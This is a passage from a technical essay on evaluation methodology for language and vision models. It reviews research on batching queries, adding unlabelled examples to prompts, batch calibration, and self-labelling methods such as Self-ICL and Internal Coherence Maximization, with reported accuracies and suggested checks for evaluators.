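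Another is a positive control, a condition known to have an effect. Correctly labelled demonstrations would be a good choice on TerraIncognita, where they raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy. If 49 correct labels make no measurable difference to a newer model, either the test is too small to detect a useful effect or the model does just as well without them. In either case, finding no effect from predicted labels would mean very little.

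The last safeguard is to decide in advance how small a difference must be to count as no difference. If an evaluator chooses two points, the 90% interval for the difference between a real batch and the predicted-labels prompt must lie entirely between −2 and +2 to show that they are equivalent. An interval from −7 to +9 includes zero, so a standard test would find no significant difference, but the interval is too wide to show equivalence.

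The evaluator should also choose the datasets before seeing which ones gain from batching. If it is too late for that, the evaluator can at least estimate the gain on fresh queries from the same datasets, so that the selection doesn't inflate it.

### What newer models add

The later version of the paper covers 14 datasets, but Jiang and colleagues still ran the five prompts only on Gemini 1.5 Pro because their budget was limited. They say it would be interesting to see whether the pattern holds for GPT-4o.

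In the closest later test, by Kisel and colleagues, GPT-4o's accuracy on ImageNet hardly changed when the batch grew from one photograph to ten, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell sharply. This doesn't contradict the TerraIncognita result. Forty-nine random wildlife photographs show each of nine species about five times, while ten photographs can show at most 1% of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. If class calibration caused the gain on TerraIncognita, it had almost no chance to work on ImageNet.

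Batching has more mixed effects on reasoning models. In *How Well Does GPT-4o Understand Vision?*, Ramachandran, Atanov and colleagues (2025) grouped images into batches to save money, having seen no significant loss of accuracy. But OpenAI's o4-mini was especially sensitive to batch size. On 500 ImageNet photographs, its accuracy dropped sharply as batches grew, while the accuracy of two other OpenAI reasoning models, o1 and o3, rose.

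The crossed design would work best on two models whose scores move in opposite directions when the same photographs are batched. If adding photographs from the dataset helps both models when each answers only one question, the difference between them probably comes from answering many questions. If it helps only one, the models differ in how they use the extra information. Changing the order of the answers wouldn't distinguish these explanations, because reasoning models can work on all 50 photographs before answering any. The evaluator would have to rely on the prompts that ask about one photograph and check the reasoning, where it is visible, to see whether the model labelled the others anyway.

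## Adding unlabelled examples to the prompt

Unlabelled photographs placed before a query can show a model the domain and the range of classes, two of the benefits that Jiang and colleagues proposed. The photographs also indicate roughly how common each class is. If 30 of 49 seem to show coyotes, a blurred dog-like shape in the next one is probably a coyote too.

Models do something similar with ordinary text. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (2024) gives the example of the word "bank", which can mean a financial institution or the edge of a river. If the text has already mentioned going to the river, the model can infer the meaning even though nothing labels the word.

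### When extra inputs can help

Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, worked out when a set of unlabelled inputs can improve a prediction. They use the example of a model that diagnoses diseases from MRI scans made by different brands of scanner. Other scans from the same machine can help only if two conditions hold:

```
I(E; S | X) > 0    The extra inputs S say something about the source E
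                   that the query X does not already show.
I(Y; E | X) > 0    The source E says something about the answer Y
                   that the query X does not already show.
```

Here `I(A; B | C)` is how much knowing A reduces uncertainty about B when C is already known. If the edge of each scan reveals the brand, the first condition fails and the extra scans add nothing. If a scan would lead to the same diagnosis whatever the brand, the second condition fails. Meeting both conditions guarantees a benefit only when the extra inputs identify the source exactly.

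These conditions concern the information available to an ideal model. A real model may benefit even when they aren't met, because it wasn't making full use of the query. Suppose 49 extra photographs help a model recognise animals that a ranger could identify with certainty from the query alone. The extra photographs can't be adding much information, so the single-query prompt was probably failing to elicit an ability the model already had. If they help only with blurred or half-hidden animals, added information is a better explanation.

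The source of an example clearly matters in handwriting recognition, because one person's 1 can look like another person's 7 and a single character reveals little about who wrote it. In *Context is Environment*, Gupta, Jegelka and colleagues (2023) trained a model to recognise handwritten digits and letters after seeing unlabelled characters by the same writer. With new writers, it got 78.7% right without extra characters, 87.2% with 25 and 87.8% with 100.

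When the same method was used to detect tumours in images from a new hospital, adding extra images lowered accuracy slightly, from 92.0% to 90.7%. When training mixed characters by different writers, adding 25 characters by one new writer raised accuracy only from 77.6% to 81.1%. A general-purpose language model may never have learned to use unlabelled images in this way.

### Problems without solutions

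Agarwal, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested unlabelled examples with a large language model in *Many-Shot In-Context Learning*. They call the method unsupervised in-context learning. The prompt listed many problems without solutions, followed by instructions or a few solved examples to show the format, and then the query. (Gadetsky and colleagues use the same name for a method that also labels the extra inputs.)

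The method could be quite effective when the prompt contained many problems, especially on complex reasoning tasks. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that if a model already has the knowledge it needs, a list of similar problems can help it find the relevant part. The method didn't work for translation into languages with little training data, such as Kurdish, which fits this explanation because English sentences alone don't show a model how to write the other language.

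Results on text classification are also mixed. One baseline in *TestNUC* (Zou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) used a separate model to find the ten unlabelled texts most similar to each query, then added them to the prompt. The accuracies below are for GPT-4o-mini on 500 texts per dataset.

| Dataset | What the model identifies | Query alone | With ten similar texts | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
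| Reddit | Topic | 53.4% | 67.0% | +13.6 |
| MTOP | Domain | 89.6% | 94.2% | +4.6 |
| StackExchange | Topic | 48.2% | 52.0% | +3.8 |
| BANKING | Customer's intent | 65.2% | 66.4% | +1.2 |
| GoEmotion | Emotion | 37.8% | 38.6% | +0.8 |
| CLINC(D) | Domain | 53.6% | 51.8% | −1.8 |
| CLINC | Customer's intent | 79.2% | 76.8% | −2.4 |
| FewEvent | Type of event | 63.0% | 57.0% | −6.0 |

The average rose by 1.7 points, but without Reddit the average change is close to zero. The Reddit gain is far too large to be due to chance. The fall on FewEvent is only about two standard errors, which would not be very surprising by chance in one of eight datasets.

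These texts also carried more information than a random sample would. Similar texts often belong to the same class, so the choice of texts gave GPT-4o-mini information from the other model about which answers were likely. To test whether seeing the dataset helps, an evaluator should draw the texts at random.

### Why the theory needs a few labels

Several recent papers prove that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, can learn from unlabelled examples in the prompt. All of them assume that the prompt also contains some correct labels.

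*When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (Li, Chang and colleagues, 2025) studies points from two equally common classes that form overlapping clouds. Only some of the points have labels. The paper proves that a simplified one-layer transformer learns to ignore the unlabelled points. In an experiment with ten labelled points, adding up to about 10,000 unlabelled ones made no difference. A network with two or more layers can use them, and current language models have many more than two.

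Unlabelled points reveal the line along which the two clouds differ, but not which end of it is "yes". For unlimited unlabelled points, the formula that Li and colleagues derived for the error rate can be rearranged as

`error = a × (1 - b) + b × (1 - a)`

where `a` is the chance that the query falls on the wrong side of the middle and `b` is the chance that the labelled points suggest the wrong end. The model is wrong if exactly one of these happens, because two mistakes cancel out. At the noise level in their experiments, the formula gives:

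| Labelled points | Error with unlimited unlabelled points |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 4 | 17% |
| 10 | 16% |

Ten labels are enough to come very close to the lowest possible error, but with none the model can only guess.

A language model usually knows what the class names mean, so it isn't in quite that position. It can tell that one group of photographs looks more like "bobcat" than "coyote" without seeing a labelled bobcat. The names may serve the same purpose as the labels in the theory, although the proofs don't cover this. If so, unlabelled photographs should help most when the model already classifies most of each group correctly. If it has mixed up two species, the photographs could make it more consistently wrong.

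Liu and Yang (2026), in *Unlabeled Data Can Provably Enhance In-Context Learning of Transformers*, extended the result to more than two classes. They constructed a four-layer transformer that estimates the centre of each class from the labelled points, then repeatedly estimates which class each unlabelled point belongs to and moves the centres accordingly. This imitates expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method. They also proved that a network can learn the crucial first layer when the other three are fixed in advance.

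With `N` labelled and `M` unlabelled points, their upper limit on the squared error of the centres shrinks in proportion to

`1 / (N + M^(1/4))`

In this expression, 10,000 unlabelled points count for as much as ten labelled ones. The expression is a worst-case guarantee, so unlabelled points may help more in practice. In small experiments with three classes and five labelled points, 20 unlabelled points improved accuracy, especially when the classes overlapped less. Like Li and colleagues, Liu and Yang assume that the classes are equally common.

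The classes don't have to form round clouds. Fan, Rosu and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Semi-Supervised Learning*, tested shapes such as a rolled-up sheet, where two points can be close in space but far apart along the sheet. Their transformer learns the shape from all the points, then classifies them using a few labels. It also worked on features of real photographs. *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics* (2026) likewise combines a few labels with many unlabelled points, but it first moves each point slightly towards its own class, which makes the classes easier to separate than they might be in a real dataset.

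### Correcting for how common each class is

*Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) uses unlabelled inputs without putting them in the prompt. The model answers each query separately and returns a probability for every class. The evaluator then divides each class's probability by its average over a set of unlabelled inputs, and picks the class with the highest result:

`corrected score for class k = p(k | x) / average p(k)`

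Each input has its own context, so the model can't use the other inputs to learn what the dataset looks like. The method therefore isolates the effect of correcting for class frequencies.

Suppose a model gives three queries probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 for "yes". The average is 0.733 for "yes" and 0.267 for "no".

| p(yes) | p(no) | Corrected yes | Corrected no | Answer before | Answer after |
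|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.23 | 0.38 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.13 | Yes | No |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.82 | 1.50 | Yes | No |

Accuracy rises from 33% to 100% if the correct answers are yes, no and no, but falls from 100% to 33% if all three are yes. The model's probabilities are the same in both cases, so they can't show whether the model is biased towards "yes" or most of the answers really are yes.

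With two classes, the correction moves the cutoff for "yes" from 0.5 to the average probability of "yes" across the queries. Unless all the probabilities are equal, some queries fall below that average, so if every correct answer is "yes", the method gets some of them wrong.

Still, it helped a lot on average. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions of Google's PaLM 2 on 13 language tasks, with one labelled demonstration per class in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 66.2% to 74.4% for the smaller version and from 75.2% to 81.1% for the larger one. About ten unlabelled inputs gave most of the benefit.

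The larger version's accuracy fell on two tasks that ask whether two texts mean the same thing, from 73.2% to 70.4% on MRPC and from 82.6% to 79.6% on QQP. In both datasets, one answer is roughly twice as common as the other, which may be why. But the smaller version improved on both, so the correction doesn't always hurt when one answer is more common. It can still help if the model's own bias is large enough.

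*Generative Calibration for In-context Learning* (2023), which proposes a similar correction, names the assumption that classes are equally common as its main limitation. An evaluator who knows the real frequencies can fix this by multiplying each corrected score by the frequency of its class. In the example, if two-thirds of the correct answers are yes, the cutoff drops to about 0.58 and all three answers become yes again.

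*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) shows how to estimate the class frequencies from unlabelled data when classes become more or less common but the inputs within each class stay the same. The method depends on first correcting the model's probabilities, which would usually take a small labelled sample for a language model with an unknown bias.

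If adding photographs to the prompt improves accuracy, an evaluator can compare the gain with that from applying Batch Calibration to the single-query answers, using the same photographs to calculate the averages. If the two gains are similar and many of the same answers change, the photographs may have helped mainly by correcting how often the model chose each class. This comparison requires the model's class probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

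### The hidden cost of balanced examples

Showing the model the same number of unlabelled photographs of each species still relies on labels, because someone had to know the species to choose the photographs. *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning* (Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues, 2022) points out that balancing a set of test inputs requires access to the labels that the model is supposed to predict.

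Transductive methods predict the answers to a whole set of test inputs together, while inductive methods treat each input separately. One leading transductive method, PT-MAP, forces its predictions to be spread equally among the classes. In one study, its accuracy fell by 18 to 20 points when the class proportions varied at random. Some other transductive methods did worse than inductive ones, which don't use the class proportions and so didn't lose accuracy.

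Image classifiers that match pictures to class names have a similar problem. According to *Realistic Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2025), the gains of earlier transductive methods depended on strong assumptions about how many classes appear in each batch. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model with Dynamic Shrinkage for Realistic Test-Time Transduction*, found that many such methods lose accuracy or collapse when a few classes dominate. Common classes distort the method's estimates of the rare ones, and the errors build up with each iteration. These are specialised methods, not language models reading a prompt, so the losses may not be the same size in language models.

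An evaluator can get a nearly balanced sample without looking at any labels by drawing at random from a balanced dataset. The photographs that raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the wildlife test were drawn this way, so they showed all nine species fairly evenly. But the people who built the dataset had already used the labels to balance it.

A ranger's photographs would not show every species equally often. In a random sample of 49 pictures from a balanced set of nine species, a given species has only about a 0.3% chance of being missing. If bobcats appear in 1% of the pictures from a real forest, a random sample of 49 has a 61% chance of including no bobcat. A gain that depends on seeing every species might therefore disappear with the ranger's photographs.

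### Choosing the extra inputs

A separate pool of unlabelled inputs is usually the better source for a benchmark, because the evaluator can fix the pool in advance and give the same inputs to every model. The pool should come from the same source as the queries, and the evaluator should remove near-duplicates of any query.

Taking the unlabelled examples from the test set makes sense when the real user would also have all the inputs at once. For example, a ranger who has just collected a memory card with 500 pictures can show the model any of them. But one test question may contain a fact that answers another, and adding or removing queries can change the model's answers to the others.

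The class frequencies should match those in the intended use. If the evaluator doesn't know those frequencies, several mixes are worth testing. *Batch-Conditioned Semantic Anchors for Robust Transductive Adaptation of Vision--Language Models* (2026) does this for image classifiers by drawing some batches from only a few of the possible classes. For a prompt, the evaluator could keep the queries the same and vary only the extra photographs.

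The control with unrelated photographs is useful here too, and intermediate conditions help to separate the three kinds of information:

| Extra photographs | Same domain | Shows the classes | Realistic frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street scenes | No | No | No |
| Empty frames from the same cameras | Yes | No | No |
| The nine species in unrealistic proportions | Yes | Yes | No |
| A random sample from the same cameras | Yes | Yes | Yes |

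The empty frames show the model the setting without suggesting any particular species. If they help as much as the random sample does, the model probably benefits from seeing the setting rather than the animals. The third row requires labels, so the evaluator should use photographs from outside the test set and treat the result as a diagnostic, not as the reported score.

### When the score is still zero-shot

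A score can still be zero-shot if the prompt adds only unlabelled examples, but a prompt that lists 100 unsolved problems and then four solved ones is not zero-shot, even if the solved ones only show the format. For the same reason, the 13-task averages for Batch Calibration aren't zero-shot scores, although Zhou and colleagues call the correction itself zero-shot because it uses only unlabelled test inputs.

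Labels can also affect a score without appearing in the prompt. An adjustable version of Zhou and colleagues' method uses labelled examples to choose how strongly to correct. For the smaller PaLM 2, this raised accuracy on MRPC from 68.6% to 74.3%. An evaluator might also use labels to balance the extra photographs or to decide how many to include. The prompt would still meet the definition of zero-shot, but using the term without mentioning the labels would mislead a reader who assumes none were used.

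Evaluators should therefore report each score with the number of extra inputs, where they came from and whether anyone used labels to choose them. For example, an evaluator could write "zero-shot, with 49 unlabelled photographs per query, drawn at random from a class-balanced test set".

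## Feeding a model its own predicted labels

When a model labels its own examples, the labels add no outside knowledge of the right answers. Anyone with the same photographs and the same model could generate them. In the notation from the section on unlabelled examples,

`I(Y; ŷ_1, …, ŷ_m | x, u_1, …, u_m) = 0`

This means that someone who already has the query `x` and the extra inputs `u` learns nothing more about the correct answer `Y` from the predicted labels `ŷ`. An ideal model would be just as accurate without them. Yet Gemini 1.5 Pro classified the wildlife photographs more accurately with predicted labels than with unlabelled photographs alone, and other models' accuracy has improved far more.

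*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail et al., 2026) traces the missing supervision to pretraining, when a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. It argues that labelling examples and checking them against each other draws out what the model learned then. The method should therefore work when the probabilities a model learns in pretraining match the process that produced the true answers, and fail when they don't.

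### What the labels can supply

The simplest information a label provides is the answer format. A completed example shows that the answer should be a single word, such as "coyote", rather than a paragraph. Fifty labels also give an estimate of how common each class is, based on the model's own predictions.

Labels in the prompt can also settle how the model treats ambiguous cases. Suppose a model has to file news stories under "sports" or "business", and some are about the sale of a football club. If the model is asked about these stories separately, it may file some under each heading. If the prompt contains three earlier stories about club sales filed under "business", the model will probably file the next one there too. This raises accuracy if the people who labelled the dataset made the same choice, and lowers it otherwise.

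The last possibility is that the model benefits from extra computation. A model that answers with a single word does a limited amount of computation before writing it, but with 49 predicted labels in the prompt, it can also use the results of 49 earlier runs.

Wrong labels don't spoil all of these equally. Random labels show the format perfectly well, but they can't show a consistent criterion.

### Random labels and copied labels

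*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones and found that accuracy barely fell. According to *SELF-ICL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023), three other features mattered much more: realistic inputs, the right set of possible labels, and a format that pairs each input with a label.

*Z-ICL* (Lyu, Min and colleagues, 2022) found a similar result with GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model. Across nine sets of reviews and tweets, GPT-J's accuracy averaged 57.8% with no demonstrations, 68.8% with 16 randomly labelled ones and 69.4% with 16 correctly labelled ones. Randomly labelled demonstrations gave almost all of the benefit, though on a two-class task about half of random labels are correct by chance.

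Labels matter more when an example closely resembles the query. Lyu and colleagues put an exact copy of the query among the demonstrations, with either the right label or the wrong one. In what they call the copying effect, GPT-J repeated the copy's label 91% of the time when that label was right and 74% of the time when it was wrong.

Copying is especially risky with self-generated labels, because a model tends to make the same mistake on similar inputs. If a camera takes ten pictures of one bobcat and the model labels nine of them as coyotes, it will probably label the tenth as a coyote too.

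Choosing the examples most similar to each query can therefore lower accuracy. When GPT-J's prompt contained the most similar sentences from a large collection of text, with random labels, its accuracy on customer reviews fell from 73.2% to 62.1%. Lyu and colleagues then used the sentences next to them in the original text and replaced the labels with synonyms, such as "good" for "great", and accuracy rose to 80.1%.

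### Examples that the model invents

In Self-ICL, the model writes the extra inputs as well as the labels:

1. The model reads the query and a description of the task, and writes three new questions of the same kind.
2. It answers each new question in a separate prompt.
3. It answers the query after reading the three questions and its answers to them.

The prompt in the first step asks for "new", "diverse" and "creative" questions to reduce copying. Since the evaluator takes only the query from the dataset, any gain must come from getting the model to use its abilities better.

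The gain was small but fairly consistent. On 23 difficult reasoning tasks, the accuracy of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, rose from 50.8% to 53.9%, or about 170 more correct answers out of 5,511. Accuracy rose on 18 tasks and fell on five. With random labels on the invented questions, overall accuracy was between those two percentages, so the labels themselves accounted for part of the gain.

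Three real demonstrations with correct labels gave 55.5% accuracy. Self-ICL matched that only when the model also wrote out its reasoning, and the paper's list of costs suggests that the real demonstrations contained no reasoning. When neither method used reasoning, invented examples gave two-thirds of the benefit of real ones.

The worst result came from Temporal Sequences, a set of puzzles about when someone could have visited a place. Accuracy fell by 22 points, from 57.6% to 35.6%. Most of the drop came from adding demonstrations at all, not from wrong labels, since the model got only 39.2% even with real, correctly labelled demonstrations.

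Some of the results for a later model, GPT-3.5, probably reflect formatting. On a set of yes/no puzzles about who is lying, Self-ICL raised its accuracy from 15.2% to 38.4%. On yes/no questions about causes, it lowered accuracy from 42.2% to 12.3%. Guessing would get about half of these questions right, so scores this low suggest the model often gave no usable answer. Chen and colleagues note that this model was more likely to ignore formatting instructions.

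### Relabelling in rounds

In Self-ICL the model labels each example once. Gadetsky and colleagues have it revise the labels several times, using the other labels as context. Their aim is to find the set of labels that the model considers most probable as a whole. They use the joint score from the alternating layout, averaged over many orders. For `N` inputs in one order, it is

`(1/N) × Σ log p(y_n | x_1, y_1, …, x_(n-1), y_(n-1), x_n)`

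A label can have the highest joint score even when the model gives another label a higher probability for the photograph alone. Suppose photo 1 is blurred, and the model gives "coyote" a probability of 0.55 and "bobcat" 0.45. For photo 2, the model gives each label 0.5 if photo 1 is labelled "coyote", but gives "bobcat" 0.9 if photo 1 is labelled "bobcat".

| Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Joint probability |
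|---|---|---|
| Coyote | Coyote | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 |
| Coyote | Bobcat | 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275 |
| Bobcat | Coyote | 0.45 × 0.1 = 0.045 |
| Bobcat | Bobcat | 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405 |

The best pair of labels is two bobcats, although the model would have called photo 1 a coyote.

Larger sets have too many combinations of labels to check them all. Fifty photographs and nine species, for example, allow about 5 × 10⁴⁷. The team developed two shortcuts. One changes the model's weights to raise the joint score, which goes beyond changing how queries are packaged. The other, unsupervised in-context learning, changes only the prompt.

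The method starts by having the model answer each input alone. In each later round, the model answers every input again after reading a random selection of other inputs with their labels from the previous round. The selection never includes the input itself, which prevents the most direct kind of copying. The model usually answers five times with different selections, and the majority answer becomes the new label. After five rounds, the labelled examples go into the prompts for the test queries. With 2,000 unlabelled examples, this process takes 52,000 prompts before the first test query.

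| Model | Test | Alone | Self-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Average of 13 language tasks | 60.1% | 79.3% | 82.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 42.5% | 52.8% | 55.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU-Pro | 23.7% | 33.1% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | GSM8K | 52.2% | 91.4% | 89.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MMLU-Pro | 37.3% | 36.4% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4o | 100 ImageNet classes | 76.1% | 79.0% | 79.5% |
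| GPT-4o | MMMU | 66.4% | 68.6% | Not tested |

MMLU-Pro is a hard multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and MMMU is a university-level test with images. GPT-4o used only two rounds of relabelling on ImageNet.

Accuracy with self-labels was usually close to accuracy with true labels, except on some image tasks. For example, on questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, self-labels raised the OpenFlamingo model's accuracy from 41.6% to 46.7%, while true labels raised it to 55.8%.

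Gadetsky and colleagues also balanced the classes in the language datasets, balanced the labels again when choosing examples for a prompt, and removed badly formatted responses from the examples by hand. They say that balancing prevents biased predictions and that the filtering improved the examples for open-ended tasks. An evaluator who skips these steps may get a smaller gain.

### Gains that start from a weak baseline

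Llama-3.1-8B is a base model, which has learned to continue text but has had no further training in following instructions. Its accuracy on single queries was often close to what guessing would give:

| Task | Guessing | Alone | Self-labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ: is a sentence subjective or objective? | 50% | 42.9% | 74.2% | 89.2% |
| MNLI: does one text follow from another? | 33% | 34.3% | 65.9% | 66.6% |
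| QNLI: does a text answer a question? | 50% | 55.5% | 67.4% | 74.5% |
| PIQA: which practical solution works? | 50% | 59.0% | 78.4% | 79.1% |

For SUBJ, the prompt was just the sentence followed by "The sentence is", which the model had to complete with a class name. Nothing else in the prompt explained the task. A few completed examples make the task much clearer, even if some of the labels are wrong.

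On MNLI, if the model was as inaccurate on the unlabelled examples as on the test, its first labels were no better than guesses. Its final score was still within a point of its score with true labels. The early rounds must have taught it mainly about the format and the possible answers, which made its later labels more accurate.

The 39-point rise for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K probably has a similar explanation. True demonstrations raised its accuracy to 89.9%, so it could already solve most of these problems with a suitable prompt. The self-labeled examples contained the model's own worked solutions, selected for good formatting. If many of its single-query responses rambled or had no readable answer, these examples could have fixed that without improving its mathematics. The paper doesn't report how many answers were unreadable, so the size of this effect is unknown.

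On MMLU-Pro, where self-labels lowered the same model's accuracy slightly, true labels added only 1.4 points. There was little for any demonstrations to elicit.

Gains over a stronger baseline are much smaller. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to follow instructions, the team's methods beat step-by-step reasoning by about five points on SST2, a set of film reviews, and four on RTE, another test of whether one text follows from another. For the 8-billion-parameter base model, self-labels beat step-by-step reasoning by 14 and 23 points on the same tests. GPT-4o gained one to three points on its three tests. Most of the largest gains therefore seem to come from single-query prompts that suited base models badly, though models that follow instructions well still gain a few points.

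### Searching for labels that fit together

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, look for a consistent set of labels more directly, with a method called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). It gives each set of labels the score

`α × Σ log p(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples) - contradictions`

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from all the others, whereas the joint score of Gadetsky and colleagues uses only the labels earlier in the prompt. The second part counts pairs of labels that can't both be right, such as "true" for two different answers to the same mathematics problem. The weight `α` starts at 50.

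The search begins with a few random labels, typically eight. It then picks an example, gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, the change stays. If the score falls by an amount `d`, the change still stays with probability

`exp(-d / T)`

where the temperature `T` starts at 10 and gradually falls. A change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of staying at first, and a 14% chance once the temperature has dropped to 1. Accepting some bad changes early on makes it less likely that the search gets stuck with its first labels.

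Wen and colleagues tested ICM with base models on judging whether solutions to GSM8K problems were correct, whether statements were true, and which of two responses was more helpful and harmless. Asked alone, the models were right 48%, 60% and 50% of the time, respectively. With ICM's labels, they did about as well as with true labels on the first two tasks, and better than with labels from individual human annotators on the third.

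In another test, the model had to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. With ICM's labels in the prompt, it was right 80% of the time, about the same as with true labels. Human annotators were right 60% of the time.

A further experiment supports the idea that consistency matters. The team made a second set of labels that was as accurate as ICM's but had its errors placed at random. ICM's labels worked substantially better in the prompt. Suppose ICM's errors are all on sarcastic reviews, such as "Great, another broken phone". The model would probably misjudge those anyway, and the labels still follow a clear rule for all the other reviews. Random errors would affect every kind of review, making the rule less clear for all of them.

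But the model has to know the rule already. Wen and colleagues generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always made that one the correct choice. They told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing, because it had no true labels to reveal this preference and nothing in the poems or the instructions pointed to it.

### Simpler methods do nearly as well

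ICM may be more elaborate than these tasks require. Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested simpler methods on the same datasets in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. On the three main tasks, they found that random labels alone closed between 53% and 93% of the gap between single queries and many true labels.

On the helpfulness task, one example with a random label came within a point of using true labels. On GSM8K, accuracy with random labels leveled off at about 61% with four examples, while true labels raised it to about 68% with 16. On the blog posts, random labels did worse than no examples.

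To improve on random labels, the team first labelled eight examples with the model's single-query answers. With those eight in the prompt, the model labelled more examples, and the team put 128 of these in the final prompt. On the blog posts, one round of self-labelling was enough to match true labels. The process took about 40 minutes for 1,000 examples, whereas ICM took hours for 256.

Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On the helpfulness task, the accuracy of its labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before ICM had labelled all 256 examples. Wen and colleagues confirmed that the settings were the same as in their paper. Stopping at 75% would have avoided the drop, but someone without true labels wouldn't know when to stop.

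Two details of the original experiments make ICM's gains harder to interpret. The first is a stray space at the end of each prompt. Llama models usually treat the space before a word as part of that word, so a prompt that ends in a space leads them to predict a number. Removing the space raised accuracy slightly for single queries and more for prompts with random labels. On the blog posts, single-query accuracy was about 65% in the original experiments and about 75% in the new tests, while accuracy with true labels was 80% in the original and about 78% in the new tests. The gap between the two, which is the room for improvement, shrank from 15 points to three, possibly in part because of the different prompt.

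In the test of true statements, the contradiction rule required two answers to share a label if both were true or both were false. Checking this rule requires the correct labels. If the model recognises one false answer, the rule can reveal that several others are false too, so part of the gain on this test may have come from supervision.

When training sets grew from about 2,000 examples to 30,000, fine-tuning on true labels improved more than fine-tuning on the model's own labels. Shrivastava and colleagues suggest that the model learns something new from the larger sets of true labels, which it can't do from its own labels.

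### How self-labels go wrong

The most obvious failure is giving every example the same label. After 49 photographs labelled "coyote", a model might give "coyote" a probability of 0.98 for the next photograph, whatever it shows. The average log probability of these useless labels is then about −0.02, which is a better score than the −0.22 or so that the correct labels would get with an average probability of 0.8.

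Gadetsky and colleagues saw this collapse when they trained a model to raise the joint score, so they added a reward for using a range of answers. Wen and colleagues found that without the contradiction rule, ICM nearly always collapsed on the helpfulness task. That task includes each pair of responses in both orders, and under the rule A can't be better than B while B is better than A, so exactly half of the labels must be "true". The rule prevents collapse by fixing the class frequencies, which works only because the evaluator knows them.

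Labels can also settle on a criterion that is consistent but wrong. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, asked models to judge whether political statements were true. Most of the unsupervised methods they tried sorted the statements by political leaning instead, although the prompt clearly asked about truth. In another test, they mixed mathematics solutions with political opinions that have no correct answer, and after repeated self-labelling the model marked every liberal opinion as correct. Such labels would look stable from one round to the next, and the model would be confident in them.

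Adding more predicted labels can lower accuracy when many of them are wrong. *MAPLE* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash 20 correctly labelled examples and between 20 and 100 with predicted labels. As the number of randomly chosen examples with predicted labels increased from 20 to 100, accuracy on questions about dates rose from 52.1% to 56.4%, but accuracy on GPQA fell from 36.2% to 33.1%. If the predictions on GPQA were about as accurate as the test answers, roughly two-thirds of the added labels were wrong. Choosing the examples more carefully kept GPQA accuracy at about 37%. These scores aren't zero-shot, because the model was also given 20 correct labels.

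Some small models can't use demonstrations well. Llama-3.2-1B classified 68.6% of film reviews correctly without demonstrations, 61.0% when given demonstrations with true labels, and 54.3% when given demonstrations with its own labels. The larger Llama-3.2-3B rose from 72.4% to 93.3% with its own labels. Gadetsky and colleagues therefore expect self-labels to help only when true labels would help too.

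### Checks for each round

An evaluator can catch a collapse without any true labels by counting how often each class appears in each round. The effective number of classes puts this in one figure. If `q_k` is the share of labels in class `k`, it is

`exp(-Σ q_k log q_k)`

The effective number of labels, computed as the exponential of their entropy, is 9 when nine species are equally common and 1 when every label is the same. If 60% of the labels are "coyote" and the other eight species have 5% each, it is about 4.5. A low number can be correct where most of the animals are coyotes, so a steep fall between rounds is a better warning than a low number alone.

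The evaluator should also record how many labels change in each round to see when the process settles. The labels may still be wrong at that point. A small set of true labels, kept out of the prompts, shows whether the changes are mostly corrections or new mistakes. If the evaluator uses that set to decide when to stop, they should say so in the report.

To find out what the labels contribute, the evaluator can compare five prompts with the same inputs in the same order, apart from the first, which contains only the query. The numbers here are invented:

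| Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Query alone | 60% |
| Extra inputs without labels | 62% |
| Extra inputs with shuffled self-labels | 68% |
| Extra inputs with self-labels | 71% |
| Extra inputs with true labels | 73% |

In this example, adding the self-labels to the unlabelled inputs raises accuracy by nine points. Six of those points remain when the labels are shuffled, so they come from the format or the class frequencies. The other three depend on which label goes with which input. Using several shuffles gives a more reliable result than using one, because a few labels will land on the right inputs by chance.

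The comparison should control separately for extra computation. If the self-labelled score comes from a majority vote over five prompts, the single-query baseline should also use a majority vote over five answers.

The last row is the true-label ceiling, though a self-labelled score can land slightly above it by chance. The share of the available gain that self-labels achieve is

`(self-labels - alone) / (true labels - alone)`

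For Llama-3.1-8B's average over 13 tasks, this is 19.2 of 22.5 points, or 85%. For GPT-4o on ImageNet, it is 2.9 of 3.4 points, also 85%. The share alone would make the two results look the same, so the evaluator should also report the gain in points. When true labels add only a point or two, as for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MMLU-Pro, the share is mostly noise.

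## Comparing scores between models and between reports

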